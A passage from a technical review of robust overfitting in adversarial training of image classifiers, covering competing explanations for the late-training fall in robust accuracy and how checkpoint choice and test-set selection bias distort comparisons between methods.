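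Label noise could also explain why clean accuracy does not fall along with robust accuracy. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) found that error under a PGD attack rose sharply as the share of random training labels grew, while clean error rose much more slowly. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for squared loss. If a sufficiently smooth function fits its training data more closely than the label noise should allow, its loss under attack must be higher on new data than on the training data. The result concerns the size of this gap and does not explain why robust accuracy first rises and then falls.

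### Images with a small loss

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They ran PGD training on CIFAR-10 with a pre-activation ResNet-18 and left out images according to their current loss. Robust accuracy still declined when they dropped images with a large loss at epoch 100, but not when they dropped images with a small loss from the start of training. They conclude that images on which the attack has become too weak cause the decline.

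A further test by Yu and colleagues brings the two positions closer. They found that the decline came mainly from images whose loss became small only after the first learning-rate cut. These images had a larger loss for the first half of training, so they are probably not the easiest ones by Liu and colleagues' measure. Dropping every image once its loss is small stops the network from fitting any image closely, whether easy or hard, so this experiment also prevents memorization.

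The large-loss result is harder to reconcile with the explanation that networks memorize hard images. If the hardest images alone caused the decline, dropping them at epoch 100 should have helped. Images of medium difficulty may be enough to cause it. Liu and colleagues found that adding progressively harder images to the easiest 10,000 improved robust accuracy only if they also stopped training early.

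Yu and colleagues then trained on all the images but raised the loss of any that fell below 1.5. A loss of 1.5 means that the network gives the correct class a probability of just 22%, so "small loss" covers far more than the easiest images. They raised the loss in two ways:

- **Loss scaling** multiplies the loss of these images. Accuracy under 20-step PGD barely fell, from 56.90% at the best checkpoint to 56.87% at the final one. Under AutoAttack, however, the final network scored only 26.93%, against 42.08% for PGD training. Much of the apparent robustness came from making the network harder for PGD to attack.
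- **Weight perturbation** shifts the weights in a direction that raises the loss of these images before each update. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell only from 50.70% to 50.32%, which is much better support for their explanation.

*Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) combined this weight perturbation with a remedy from Dong, Xu and colleagues' work on memorization, a penalty on predictions that stray from their own running average. The combination was no more robust than weight perturbation alone, possibly because both remedies limit confidence on training images. With weight perturbation, the network gave the correct class an average probability of only about 0.4 on the training data at epoch 200.

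### Sharp minima

Another explanation is that training moves the weights toward a sharper minimum of the training loss, where small changes to the weights raise the loss more steeply. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, perturbed the weights of trained networks and measured how much the loss under attack rose. Networks at flatter minima, where the loss rose less, tended to be more robust on new images, and the minima became much sharper during robust overfitting.

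Dong, Xu and colleagues compared four measures of network complexity with the gap between robust training and test accuracy. Two measured the size of the weights, one the curvature of the loss as the input changes, and one the flatness of the loss as the weights change. The first three sometimes indicated lower complexity for networks trained on random labels than for networks trained on true ones, while flatness was more reliable.

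Sharpness could still be a symptom rather than a cause of the fall in robust test accuracy. Fitting hard images requires a more intricate decision boundary, which could itself make the loss more sensitive to the weights. The success of weight perturbation does not prove that sharpness is the cause, because weight perturbation also stops the network from fitting its training images closely.

### The cut in the learning rate

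None of these explanations accounts for why the decline on CIFAR-10 begins just after the learning rate falls. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, treat adversarial training as a game between an attacker and the network. Cutting the learning rate lets the network fit its training images more closely, while the attack stays equally strong. The network then memorizes non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label but are easy for an attack to change. Their remedy, ReBAT, restores the balance by restraining the network or strengthening the attack.

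A learning-rate cut can trigger the decline but is not necessary for it. Robust accuracy also fell in Dong, Liu and Shang's runs at a fixed learning rate, and it fell before the first cut in Rice and colleagues' SVHN runs. The experiment with 5,000 altered images is also hard to reconcile with the game explanation, because the perturbations never changed during training and there was no attacker to fall behind. Overfitting to adversarial images can therefore happen without the game, although the game may still play a part in PGD training.

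### Features shared between classes

Wei and colleagues propose that robust test accuracy falls because the network comes to rely less on features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Wheels help to distinguish a car from a frog, but they also raise the score for "truck". Once the training loss is low, this makes it harder to reduce the loss further, so the network shifts to features that only one class has. That leaves it with fewer features for classifying new images under attack.

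To measure this, they calculated how much each feature in the network's last hidden layer contributes to each class's score on attacked test images. They compared the pattern of contributions for every pair of classes and added up the positive similarities. At a radius of 8/255, this total was 16.7 at epoch 10, 25.6 at the best checkpoint and 9.0 at the final one. At 2/255, where robust overfitting is mild, the total hardly changed between the best and final checkpoints.

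The total does not track robustness throughout training, since the final checkpoint has a much lower total than the checkpoint from epoch 10 but is more robust. Wei and colleagues also did not force a network to keep its shared features while holding everything else fixed, so the evidence for the link is only correlational.

They support it with a linear model of three classes. Each class has one feature of its own and shares one with each of the other two, and every feature that is present has mean μ and standard deviation σ. Under the worst attack of radius ε, the correct class leads a rival class j by

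$$w_1\,(x_{\text{own}} - 2\varepsilon) + w_2\,(x_{\text{shared},\,j} - 2\varepsilon)$$

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights on own and shared features, and the shared feature in the formula is the one that class j lacks. The attack aims at whichever rival is closer. On average, a unit of weight on the class's own feature therefore adds μ − 2ε to the lead, while a unit on shared features adds only μ − σ/√π − 2ε. Once the radius exceeds (μ − σ/√π)/2, training sets w₂ to zero but keeps w₁ positive.

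Wei and colleagues also prove that raising w₂ as far as w₁ makes the correct class more likely to beat either rival alone. But as the radius approaches μ/2, the largest the model allows, raising w₂ from zero to w₁ lowers the probability of beating both at once from 1/2 to 1/3. The model gives a reason for training to drop shared features, but it does not show that dropping them always lowers accuracy.

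### A proof that a few unlearnable images are enough

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, by Lee and Chung, gives the most detailed theory of the decline. They prove that a simple network becomes robust if it can learn a useful feature from every training example, but loses this robustness if even a few examples lack a useful feature it can learn.

Each of the N training examples has a label y of +1 or −1 and consists of P patches, each a list of d numbers. One patch carries a signal of strength α, either αyu or αyv, where u and v are perpendicular directions. The other patches contain only Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_n. The network has m filters w_r and computes

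$$f(X) = \sum_{r=1}^{m}\sum_{p=1}^{P} \langle w_r, x_p\rangle^3$$

Lee and Chung keep the filters perpendicular to v, so the network cannot see that signal. Examples that carry v are the "unlearnable" ones, and the theorem allows at most about log d of them. The proof also makes these assumptions:

- Training uses gradient descent on all the examples at once, with a fixed learning rate η and small random starting weights of scale σ₀.
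- The attack during training can alter only the signal patch, along the direction of the signal. The attack at test time can alter every patch.
- The radius is larger than σ_n but smaller than α.
- The dimension d is at least about N², and α is at least about σ_n√d / N^(1/3).

The result depends on the cubes, because the gradient of a cube is proportional to the square of the filter's response. A small response therefore grows slowly at first and then very fast. The learnable examples all push the filters towards u, and the network learns u after about T₀ steps. The loss on these examples then becomes small, and so do their gradients.

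An unlearnable example still has a large loss, which the network can reduce only by fitting the noise in that example's other patches. The response to this noise starts at about σ₀σ_n√d. Only one example in N pushes on it, so it takes about T₁ steps to become large:

$$T_0 \approx \frac{1}{\eta\,\alpha^3\sigma_0}, \qquad T_1 \approx \frac{N}{\eta\,\sigma_0\,\sigma_n^3\,d^{3/2}}$$

The ratio T₁/T₀ is N(α / σ_n√d)³. The assumption about α keeps this above roughly 1, so the network learns the real signal before it memorizes noise. It memorizes noise only if the training set contains unlearnable examples. An attacker can then add the memorized noise pattern to a new example and overpower the signal, so error under attack is at least about one half. Without unlearnable examples, error under attack on new learnable examples approaches zero. In both cases the network has learned u, which fits the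 high clean accuracy of real networks after their robust accuracy falls.

The theorem does not fully describe real training. Both times are inversely proportional to the learning rate, so a lower rate would delay memorization, whereas on CIFAR-10 robust test accuracy declines after the learning rate is cut. The training attack also cannot change the noise patches, so the network never trains against the perturbations that defeat it. Lee and Chung argue that failure even in this idealized setting shows how basic the problem is, but in PGD training the same attack can be used for both training and testing. Their simulation shows the predicted collapse, but its 200 examples have dimension 100, far below the N² that the theorem requires.

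### Evidence from unlearnable CIFAR-10 images

To look for unlearnable images in real data, Lee and Chung trained 60 ResNet-18 networks, using six training methods and ten random seeds per method. At their most robust epochs, all 60 misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 training images under PGD-10. When Lee and Chung gave these images random labels and repeated PGD training, the network still fitted nearly all of them, and the robust test accuracy curve looked the same. Randomizing the labels of as many learnable images greatly reduced test accuracy. The network apparently learns nothing useful from the correct labels of the unlearnable images.

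In another experiment, Lee and Chung replaced up to 20% of the learnable training images with unlearnable ones, and robust overfitting became worse as the share rose. This pattern holds less well across network sizes. A WRN-34-10 has 1,559 unlearnable images, less than a third as many as a ResNet-18. Yet in Yu and colleagues' runs with PGD training, accuracy under 20-step PGD fell by 8.2 points for a WRN-34-10 and 7.9 for a pre-activation ResNet-18. Larger networks may memorize the remaining unlearnable images more easily, but Lee and Chung did not test this.

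Lee and Chung found that between the best checkpoint and the final one, PGD training lost robustness on 10.21% of the test images and gained it on 3.30%, while TRADES lost it on 7.32% and gained it on 3.72%. The decline in robust test accuracy is therefore the net result of losses and gains, and it is smaller for TRADES mainly because TRADES loses robustness on fewer images.

### Compatible explanations and conflicting predictions

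Several of these explanations could describe parts of one process. One-hot labels are too confident under attack, both because some images are ambiguous and because the labels stay the same when the images are perturbed. Lowering the learning rate could then make the network memorize those labels faster, rely less on shared features, and settle in a sharper minimum.

The predictions differ for radii above 8/255. Liu and colleagues' theorems imply that overfitting keeps getting worse as the radius grows, as long as the network can still fit its training images. Wei and colleagues expect it to become milder, because the network learns fewer shared features and so has fewer to lose. Their measure of shared features peaks at 17.5 for a radius of 16/255, compared with 25.6 for 8/255. The measured falls in robust accuracy stay about the same as a fraction of peak robust accuracy, so they don't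 favor either prediction.

The explanations also differ on whether robust test accuracy should peak at the same time for all training methods. If a cut in the learning rate were the only trigger for the fall, all methods with the same schedule would peak just after the cut. If memorization is the cause, the timing of the peak should depend on how strongly each method pushes the network to fit the hardest training images.

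Dong, Xu and colleagues found a large difference of this kind between PGD training and TRADES when they gave every CIFAR-10 image a random label. TRADES fitted the clean images first and then the attacked ones, reaching nearly 100% robust training accuracy, while PGD training did not converge. The researchers attribute this failure to unstable gradients. A tiny change in the weights can lead the attack to a different perturbation, which can abruptly change the gradient that PGD training follows. Both methods fit the training set when the labels are true, so the experiment suggests that they may memorize at different speeds but does not show how far apart their peaks should be.

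Lee and Chung's theory makes a clearer prediction for adversarial distillation, in which a student network learns to match the class probabilities of a robust teacher instead of one-hot labels. A teacher that is confident about the unlearnable examples has the same effect as one-hot labels, and the student memorizes noise after about T₁ steps. If the teacher is completely uncertain about those examples, the student avoids memorizing noise for at least 1/(mPz³) times as long, where z is the small initial response to noise.

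In their CIFAR-10 experiments with five distillation methods, robust accuracy fell from its peak by an average of 7.23 points when the teacher was confident and 0.53 points when it was uncertain. The two teachers also differed in architecture and training, so confidence may not be the only cause. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025), an earlier paper by Lee and Chung, reports that confident teachers also increase the variance of the student's predictions under attack, and links this increase to robust overfitting.

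No current explanation can predict the epoch at which a real network will peak, so researchers still have to find it by testing checkpoints.

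## Comparing one method's best checkpoint with another's final checkpoint

A new method can appear to beat PGD training only because its training stopped near the peak, while the baseline's training went on past it. The size of this distortion follows from simple arithmetic. With N for the new method's robust accuracy and B for the baseline's,

$$N_{\text{best}} - B_{\text{final}} = \big(N_{\text{best}} - B_{\text{best}}\big) + \big(B_{\text{best}} - B_{\text{final}}\big)$$

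The left side is the apparent gain. The first term on the right is the difference between the two methods at their best checkpoints. The second is the baseline's drop from its best checkpoint to its final one, which does not depend on the new method.

### PGD training against TRADES

Rice and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with both methods, using the same 200-epoch schedule. PGD training peaked at 56.8% robust accuracy and ended at 48.6%. TRADES peaked at 55.0% and ended at 49.4%. These four numbers allow four comparisons:

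| TRADES checkpoint | PGD training checkpoint | TRADES (%) | PGD training (%) | Lead of TRADES (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Best | 55.0 | 56.8 | −1.8 |
| Final | Final | 49.4 | 48.6 | +0.8 |
| Best | Final | 55.0 | 48.6 | +6.4 |
| Final | Best | 49.4 | 56.8 | −7.4 |

TRADES trails PGD training by 1.8 points when both are evaluated at their best checkpoints. PGD training drops 8.2 points between its best and final checkpoints, so comparing the best TRADES checkpoint with the final PGD checkpoint gives TRADES a lead of 6.4 points. Comparing the final TRADES checkpoint with the best PGD checkpoint puts PGD training 7.4 points ahead. These two results come from the same two runs but differ by 13.8 points, the sum of the two methods' drops from best to final checkpoint.

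A much smaller fall can also reverse a ranking. In the l2 runs on CIFAR-10, PGD training fell by only 2.7 points, from 71.6% at its best checkpoint to 68.9% at its final one. FGSM training fell from 70.8% to 68.4%. It trails PGD training by 0.8 points at the best checkpoints and 0.5 at the final ones, which is close to a tie for single runs on 10,000 test images. But its best checkpoint is 1.9 points ahead of PGD training's final checkpoint, so a mismatched comparison would make FGSM training, which needs less computation, look like the better method.

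### The attacks behind the TRADES figures

Rice and colleagues give three different values for the robust accuracy of TRADES at its best:

- **56.6%** is the result that Zhang and colleagues published, under a 20-step PGD attack.
- **55.9%** is the best checkpoint when Rice and colleagues ran TRADES themselves. It appears to come from the same 20-step attack, since they used the attack in the public TRADES code.
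- **55.0%** is the best checkpoint of that rerun under their own PGD-10, which was slightly stronger although it takes half as many steps.

The PGD-trained network also has two values, 57.7% under the 20-step attack and 56.8% under PGD-10. PGD-10 is the stronger attack and lowers each method's accuracy by 0.9 points, so PGD training leads the rerun by 1.8 points under both attacks. The paper's introduction compares 56.8% for PGD training with the published 56.6% for TRADES and describes the attack as the same, but the PGD training figure under the 20-step attack used for TRADES is 57.7%.

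It is less clear which attack produced TRADES's final accuracy of 49.4%. The main text pairs it with the best value from the 20-step attack, while the expanded table in the appendix pairs it with the best value from PGD-10. If it came from the 20-step attack, PGD-10 would probably give about 48.5%, and TRADES's 0.8-point lead at the final checkpoints would disappear. The 6.4-point lead in the mismatched comparison does not depend on TRADES's final accuracy.

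### How the mismatch arose

Zhang and colleagues originally compared TRADES with the network of Mądry and colleagues under the same attack, which used 20 steps of size 0.003 and a radius of 0.031, almost exactly 8/255. TRADES scored 56.61% and the Mądry network scored 47.04%, a gap of 9.6 points.

The attack was the same for both networks, but they trained for different lengths of time. Zhang and colleagues describe 100 epochs of training, but *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports that the TRADES code cuts the learning rate at epoch 75 and stops one epoch later. Mądry and colleagues' schedule first cuts the rate at epoch 100 and continues for another 100 epochs.

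Later results from Rice and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much the choice of checkpoint mattered. Under the 20-step attack, their PGD-trained network scored 57.7% at its best checkpoint. This was 1.1 points above TRADES and 10.7 points above the PGD-trained network in the published comparison, where TRADES led by 9.6 points. Accuracy fell by 8.2 points between the best and final checkpoints in Rice and colleagues' run, which leaves about 2.5 points of the 10.7-point difference for other causes.

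Several other causes are plausible. Pang and colleagues point out that the PGD training of Rice and colleagues was more robust than that of Mądry and colleagues even without early stopping, and that basic settings such as weight decay differed between the papers. The networks may also differ. Rice and colleagues say they used the same architecture as TRADES, which they describe as a WRN-28-10, but Zhang and colleagues report a WRN-34-10. The split of the gap is therefore only approximate, but the baseline's fall is by far the largest part.

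### Training TRADES to the end

To test whether TRADES also overfits, Rice and colleagues ran its public code without early stopping. They trained a pre-activation ResNet-18 and a Wide ResNet, each with two learning-rate schedules. One was the 100-epoch schedule they attribute to the TRADES paper, with cuts at epochs 75 and 90, and the other was the 200-epoch schedule of Mądry and colleagues.

Robust test accuracy declined in every run except the ResNet-18 on the 100-epoch schedule, one of four runs. Rice and colleagues suggest that this schedule effectively stopped training early and that the smaller network had less capacity to overfit. The 100-epoch schedule understates the decline in the Wide ResNet because training had not converged by the end. The 200-epoch schedule showed the full decline, and its best checkpoint was slightly more robust than the 100-epoch schedule's.

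In a reproduction of the original TRADES experiment that ran for all 100 epochs, the most robust checkpoint came just after the first learning-rate cut. The public TRADES code stops training there, so it in effect returns the best checkpoint.

On the 200-epoch schedule, the Wide ResNet's robust accuracy fell by 5.6 points according to the expanded table, or 6.5 points according to the main text, while its clean accuracy rose from 84.1% to 85.0%. TRADES overfits somewhat less than PGD training, but a TRADES network trained to the end loses most of its published advantage over Mądry and colleagues' network.

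A comparison can be unfair even when both methods use the same kind of checkpoint. Under an l2 limit, the best TRADES checkpoint reached 46.4% robust accuracy, compared with 71.6% for PGD training, and TRADES's clean accuracy fell from 84.3% to 66.1% by the end of training. Rice and colleagues found no l2 settings for CIFAR-10 in the TRADES code or paper, so they reused the attack settings from their own PGD training. The 25-point gap is more likely due to poorly suited settings than to a weakness in TRADES.

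### Short schedules as early stopping

A researcher who never selects a checkpoint can still benefit from early stopping by choosing a schedule that ends near peak robust accuracy. Published schedules vary enough for this to matter. Pang and colleagues collected the CIFAR-10 settings of 21 adversarial training methods and found training lengths from 30 to 300 epochs. The median was 120, and eight methods used 200. Pang and colleagues marked only two as stopping early, TRADES and the PGD training of Rice and colleagues.

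The number of epochs after the first cut in the learning rate matters more than the total, because robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 usually starts to fall after that cut. Eighteen of the 21 methods cut the rate in sudden steps. The time from the first cut to the end of training ranges from one epoch, for TRADES, to 150. A 2019 method by Qin and colleagues first cuts the rate at epoch 100 and ends training at epoch 110. Pang and colleagues list it as not stopping early, but its final checkpoint, 10 epochs after the cut, is close to where Wei and colleagues found the peak, at eight epochs.

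The time since the first learning-rate cut is an imperfect guide. Three of the 18 methods start at a learning rate of 0.01 instead of the usual 0.1 or so, and on SVHN robust accuracy declined before any cut because of this low starting rate. Pang and colleagues also found that the decline starts earlier with weaker weight decay, which pulls a network's weights towards zero during training.

In the FGSM runs of Rice and colleagues, final robust accuracy was 40.2% on the 200-epoch schedule but 46.8% on the 50-epoch cyclic one. If someone presented the short run as a new method and the long run as its baseline, the new method would appear to gain 6.6 points. A reader who checked only that both figures came from final checkpoints would find nothing wrong.

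The cyclic schedule came from Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), who wanted to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training. Their paper, *Fast is better than free*, reported that FGSM training from a random starting perturbation was as effective as PGD training. Their best FGSM network scored 46.06% under PGD, slightly above the 45.80% that Mądry and colleagues had published for PGD training with seven attack steps. But Wong and colleagues also trained a network with seven-step PGD using their own faster recipe, which cut the training time from about 83 hours to 69 minutes. That network scored 50.69%, 4.6 points above the FGSM network trained on a similarly short schedule.

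The 4.9-point difference between the two PGD-trained networks does not measure robust overfitting alone. Wong and colleagues note that the networks had different architectures and that the older one was tested against a weaker attack, with 20 steps and no restarts, while theirs was tested with 50 steps and ten restarts. Testing both against the stronger attack could only widen the difference. Other training settings also changed, so it is unknown how much of the difference comes from the shorter schedule.

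### Judging both methods at the final checkpoint

Suppose that both methods train for the same number of epochs and that researchers compare the two final checkpoints. The difference is then

$$N_{\text{final}} - B_{\text{final}} = \big(N_{\text{best}} - B_{\text{best}}\big) + \big(\text{fall of } B - \text{fall of } N\big)$$

A method that prevents the late-training decline in robust accuracy without reaching a higher peak still shows a gain over the baseline's final checkpoint, equal to the baseline's full drop from its peak. The gain is real for anyone who always trains to the end and keeps the last model, but stopping the baseline at its peak eliminates it.

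Both terms can be large at once. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) added synthetic images from a diffusion model to the CIFAR-10 training set. They trained a WRN-28-10 with TRADES for 400 epochs and varied the number of synthetic images while keeping the number of weight updates per epoch fixed. They chose the best checkpoint by accuracy under 40-step PGD on validation images, and the table shows its test accuracy under AutoAttack. The gains are relative to the run without synthetic images.

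| Synthetic images | Best (%) | Final (%) | Gain at best (points) | Gain at final (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37 | 45.29 | – | – |
| 50,000 | 55.71 | 48.85 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| 100,000 | 58.85 | 53.42 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| 200,000 | 59.91 | 59.11 | 5.5 | 13.8 |
| 500,000 | 62.76 | 62.77 | 8.4 | 17.5 |
| 1 million | 63.35 | 63.50 | 9.0 | 18.2 |
| 20 million | 64.27 | 64.16 | 9.9 | 18.9 |

Synthetic images make the network more robust, improving the best checkpoint by up to 9.9 points. The improvement looks about twice as large at the final checkpoint, because the run without synthetic images loses 9.1 points after its peak and the runs with at least 500,000 synthetic images lose almost nothing. In relative terms, the final checkpoint exaggerates the gain most at 50,000 images, where the gain is 2.7 times that at the best checkpoint.

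Giving both methods the same number of epochs can also favour the baseline. In further runs with a larger batch size, Wang and colleagues varied the length of training. Without synthetic images, robust accuracy peaked at epoch 86 of 400, and doubling the run to 800 epochs did not help. With 20 million synthetic images, accuracy at the best checkpoint was 63.69% after 400 epochs and 67.31% after 2,400. A comparison at 400 epochs therefore gives the baseline far more training than it can use, while the network trained with synthetic images could still gain 3.6 points from a longer run. Each method needs a schedule long enough to reach its peak and a checkpoint selection rule that does not penalise it for training past that peak.

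### Which checkpoint to report

The argument for reporting the best checkpoint is that any method can use early stopping. Early stopping requires some validation images and repeated attacks on them, but it can save a great deal of training. In the table above, the 400-epoch run without synthetic images peaked at epoch 91, so stopping there would have avoided more than three quarters of the epochs. A baseline's final checkpoint is a poor basis for judging which method can produce the more robust network, because nobody who had the baseline's best checkpoint would use the final one.

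Reporting only the best checkpoint can hide instability. Rice and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with 500,000 extra images that another classifier had labelled. Robust accuracy reached 59.8% at the best checkpoint and averaged 52.9% over the last five epochs. The smoothed curve was fairly flat, although the gap resembles robust overfitting. Even after the training error had settled, robust accuracy varied by almost 10 percentage points across epochs. This variation is far larger than the sampling error on 10,000 images, so some checkpoints really were much better than others, and finding the best one requires testing many of them.

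Catastrophic overfitting is an extreme case. When Wong and colleagues trained with FGSM from an unperturbed starting point, the final network had 0.00% robust accuracy, while early stopping gave 38.86%. Someone who saw only the higher figure would not know that training slightly longer could eliminate the network's robustness.

Reporting the final checkpoint shows how a method behaves when no one monitors training. It also requires no choice among checkpoints, so it needs no validation images and avoids inflating the result by picking a lucky epoch. Its weakness is that the result depends on the training schedule.

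Reporting both checkpoints takes little extra work once the training run has finished, and it lets readers see what kind of improvement a method offers. For example, *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023) proposes BETA, in which the attacker and the network optimize different objectives, and compares it with baselines at both the best checkpoint, chosen on validation images, and the last. BETA performs about as well as the baselines at the best checkpoint and much better at the last. This supports the claim that BETA avoids robust overfitting, but not that it produces a more robust network than an early-stopped baseline.

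The choice of checkpoint can matter even when neither method overfits noticeably. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* compares its own method, RPAT++, with ReBAT on a pre-activation ResNet-18. Under AutoAttack, RPAT++ leads by 0.28 points at the best checkpoint (51.00% against 50.72%) but by only 0.01 at the final one. When both methods train against a stronger attack, the lead is 0.34 points at the best checkpoint and zero at the final one. Leads this small are within the sampling error of the test set, and the final-checkpoint results are another reason not to rely on the leads at the best checkpoint.

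Pan and Yao argue that public leaderboards cannot show which training algorithm is better, partly because the entries differ in training length and learning-rate schedule. Their benchmark trains every method for 100 epochs on one schedule and chooses checkpoints by the same rule, so it never compares one method's best checkpoint with another's final one. However, the benchmark reports only the chosen checkpoint, so readers cannot tell how much robustness each method loses by the end of training. The single schedule may also end too soon for some methods.

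To rank methods, researchers should first present the matched comparison of best checkpoints, with the final checkpoints beside it and the full schedule stated. Because these two figures are still incomplete, Rice and colleagues urge researchers to examine learning curves as well. A small gap between the best and final checkpoints can mean that a method resists overfitting, that training ended before the decline began, or that the network was still improving. In the 400-epoch run with 20 million synthetic images and the larger batch size, for example, the two checkpoints differed by only 0.15 points, yet a run of 2,400 epochs ended 3.5 points higher.

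## Choosing the checkpoint on the test set

In most of their runs, Rice and colleagues attacked the test images throughout training, chose the checkpoint with the highest score, and reported that score. Using the same images to choose a checkpoint and to measure it makes the checkpoint look more robust than it is.

Every measured accuracy depends partly on luck, because a test set is only a sample and some checkpoints happen to suit its images better than others. The checkpoint with the highest score probably leads partly because it is more robust and partly because it happens to suit these images. The lucky part of its lead does not carry over to new images.

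### The size of the bias

Let aᵢ be the true robust accuracy of checkpoint i, meaning its accuracy under the given attack on an unlimited supply of similar images, and let âᵢ be its measured accuracy on the test set. If i* is the checkpoint with the highest measured accuracy, then

$$\text{bias} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_i \hat a_i - a_{i^*}\Big]$$

This is the expected highest score minus the true accuracy of the checkpoint that achieved it.

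Suppose that a run produces ten checkpoints, each with a true robust accuracy of 50%, and a researcher tests all ten on the same 10,000 images. The standard error of each score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{10{,}000}} = 0.005 = 0.5 \text{ points}$$

If the ten errors were independent and normally distributed, the largest would on average be 1.54 standard errors above zero. The bias would be 1.54 × 0.5, or about 0.8 points, so the researcher would on average report 50.8% for a network whose true accuracy is 50%.

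Errors from the same run are not independent, because an image that is hard for one checkpoint is usually hard for the others too. Suppose that any two checkpoints disagree on 10% of the images, with one right and the other wrong. Each image then adds +1, −1 or 0 to the difference between their numbers of correct answers. The checkpoints are equally good, so +1 and −1 are equally likely and the variance per image is 0.10. The standard error of the difference between two scores is

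$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.32 \text{ points}$$

Each checkpoint's error has a part that all ten share and a part of its own. The shared part cancels out of the difference, which leaves two independent parts with half the variance each:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.22 \text{ points}$$

The shared part raises or lowers all ten scores together, so it doesn't affect which checkpoint scores highest, and it averages to zero over all possible test sets. Only the separate parts create bias, which is now 1.54 × 0.22, or about 0.3 points.

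The same steps give the bias for other numbers of images and checkpoints:

| Test images | Equally good checkpoints | Bias with independent errors (points) | Bias with 10% disagreement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 4.3 | 1.9 |

Having 20 times as many checkpoints does not even double the bias, while having a tenth as many images roughly triples it.

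The calculation assumes that the test images are a random sample, that the errors are close to normal, that every pair of checkpoints disagrees equally often, and that the attack gives the same result each time. It also assumes that all checkpoints have the same true accuracy. This is the worst case, because the chosen checkpoint is then always the one with the largest error. If the true accuracies differ, the chosen checkpoint's error can be smaller than the largest but never larger. In a real 200-epoch run, only the checkpoints near the peak have a realistic chance of being chosen, so the rows with ten checkpoints are closer to practice.

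The 10% figure is a plausible guess. Lee and Chung's counts of lost and gained images imply that the best and final checkpoints of PGD training disagree on 13.5% of the test images, and checkpoints closer together in training probably disagree on fewer. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports the same effect for ordinary image classifiers, whose highly similar predictions let researchers reuse a test set more often before its scores become misleading. More accurate models also allow more reuse, but robust accuracy is near 50%, where sampling error is largest. At 95% accuracy, the standard error on 10,000 images would be 0.2 points instead of 0.5.

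### A direct comparison on CIFAR-10

Rice and colleagues tested whether they could choose a checkpoint without using the test images. They held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images, trained a pre-activation ResNet-18 on the rest, and used the held-out images to choose a checkpoint. That checkpoint had a robust accuracy of 53.1% on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that scored highest on the test set.

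The 0.2-point difference is 20 of the 10,000 test images. It could not have been negative if both checkpoints came from the same run, because the test-chosen checkpoint has the highest test score in its run. The difference also doesn't measure only the bias, because a choice based on 10,000 images is more reliable than one based on 1,000, so the test-chosen checkpoint may really be slightly more robust. The 53.3% figure also appears in the paper's learning-rate experiments. If it came from a run on all 50,000 training images, the difference also includes the effect of training on 1,000 fewer images.

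A single run cannot establish the average bias. If the two checkpoints disagree on 10% of examples, the difference between them has a standard error of 0.3 points, which is larger than the difference itself. The result is compatible with the calculated bias, with no bias, and with a bias twice as large as calculated.

The run does show that the peak in robust accuracy doesn't come from choosing the checkpoint on the test set. The curve for the held-out images closely followed the test curve, and a checkpoint chosen without the test images kept almost all of the peak robustness. A later paper, *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* (2023), confirms this with AutoAttack, a stronger attack. For a pre-activation ResNet-18 trained with PGD, it reports an accuracy of 48.02% at the best checkpoint, chosen on validation images, and 42.48% at the final one. This fall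 of 5.5 points is more than 20 times the difference that Rice and colleagues found between choosing on the test images and choosing on held-out images.

### Noisy curves and repeated searches

Choosing the checkpoint on the test set can add more bias when robust accuracy swings widely, as it did by almost 10 points in the run that Rice and colleagues trained with 500,000 extra images. Two checkpoints that differ by 10 points must disagree on at least 10% of the images, so they share less of their sampling error. But the last five epochs of that run had a standard deviation of 4.3 points, and sampling error explains only about 1% of that variance, so the best checkpoint, which scored 59.8%, would probably score about the same on new images.

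The 59.8% figure overstates how well the training method usually does. It is 6.9 points, or 1.6 standard deviations, above the average of the last five epochs, which is about what the best of ten or eleven random epochs would give. Someone who repeated the training and kept the last checkpoint should expect about 53%. To get close to 60%, they would need to test many epochs on validation images. Accuracy measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of 1.6 points, which is small enough to separate most good epochs from bad ones in a run this noisy.

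Searching over training settings adds more candidates. Rice and colleagues tried 13 piecewise learning-rate schedules, nine of which had peaks between 52.6% and 54.0%. If these nine were equally good, and any two of the resulting models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the images, luck in the test sample alone would put the top one 0.3 to 0.5 points above the average of the nine. The actual lead was 0.9 points. Part of it may be real, but it could also come from chance differences between single training runs.

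In a comparison between methods, most of the bias cancels if both get the same search, so it matters mainly when one gets a wider search than the other. Suppose a researcher trains a baseline once and a new method with ten different settings, and each run has ten checkpoints near its peak. If every candidate is equally robust and any two disagree on 10% of the images, the bias is 0.3 points for the baseline and 0.6 for the new method. The new method's bias is larger if separately trained networks disagree on more than 10% of the images. An advantage of 0.3 points is too small to explain a gain of several points, but it could account for a gap like the 0.28 points between RPAT++ and ReBAT.

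### Evidence from other fields

Suo, Wang and Li (2026) made the most direct measurement of how the bias grows with the number of checkpoints, in *Checkpoint Selection and Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition*. They trained networks for 80 epochs to recognize emotions in brain recordings of people watching films. They divided the recordings not used for training into pools, chose a checkpoint on one pool and scored it on another. They then compared choosing among 5 checkpoints with choosing among all 80.

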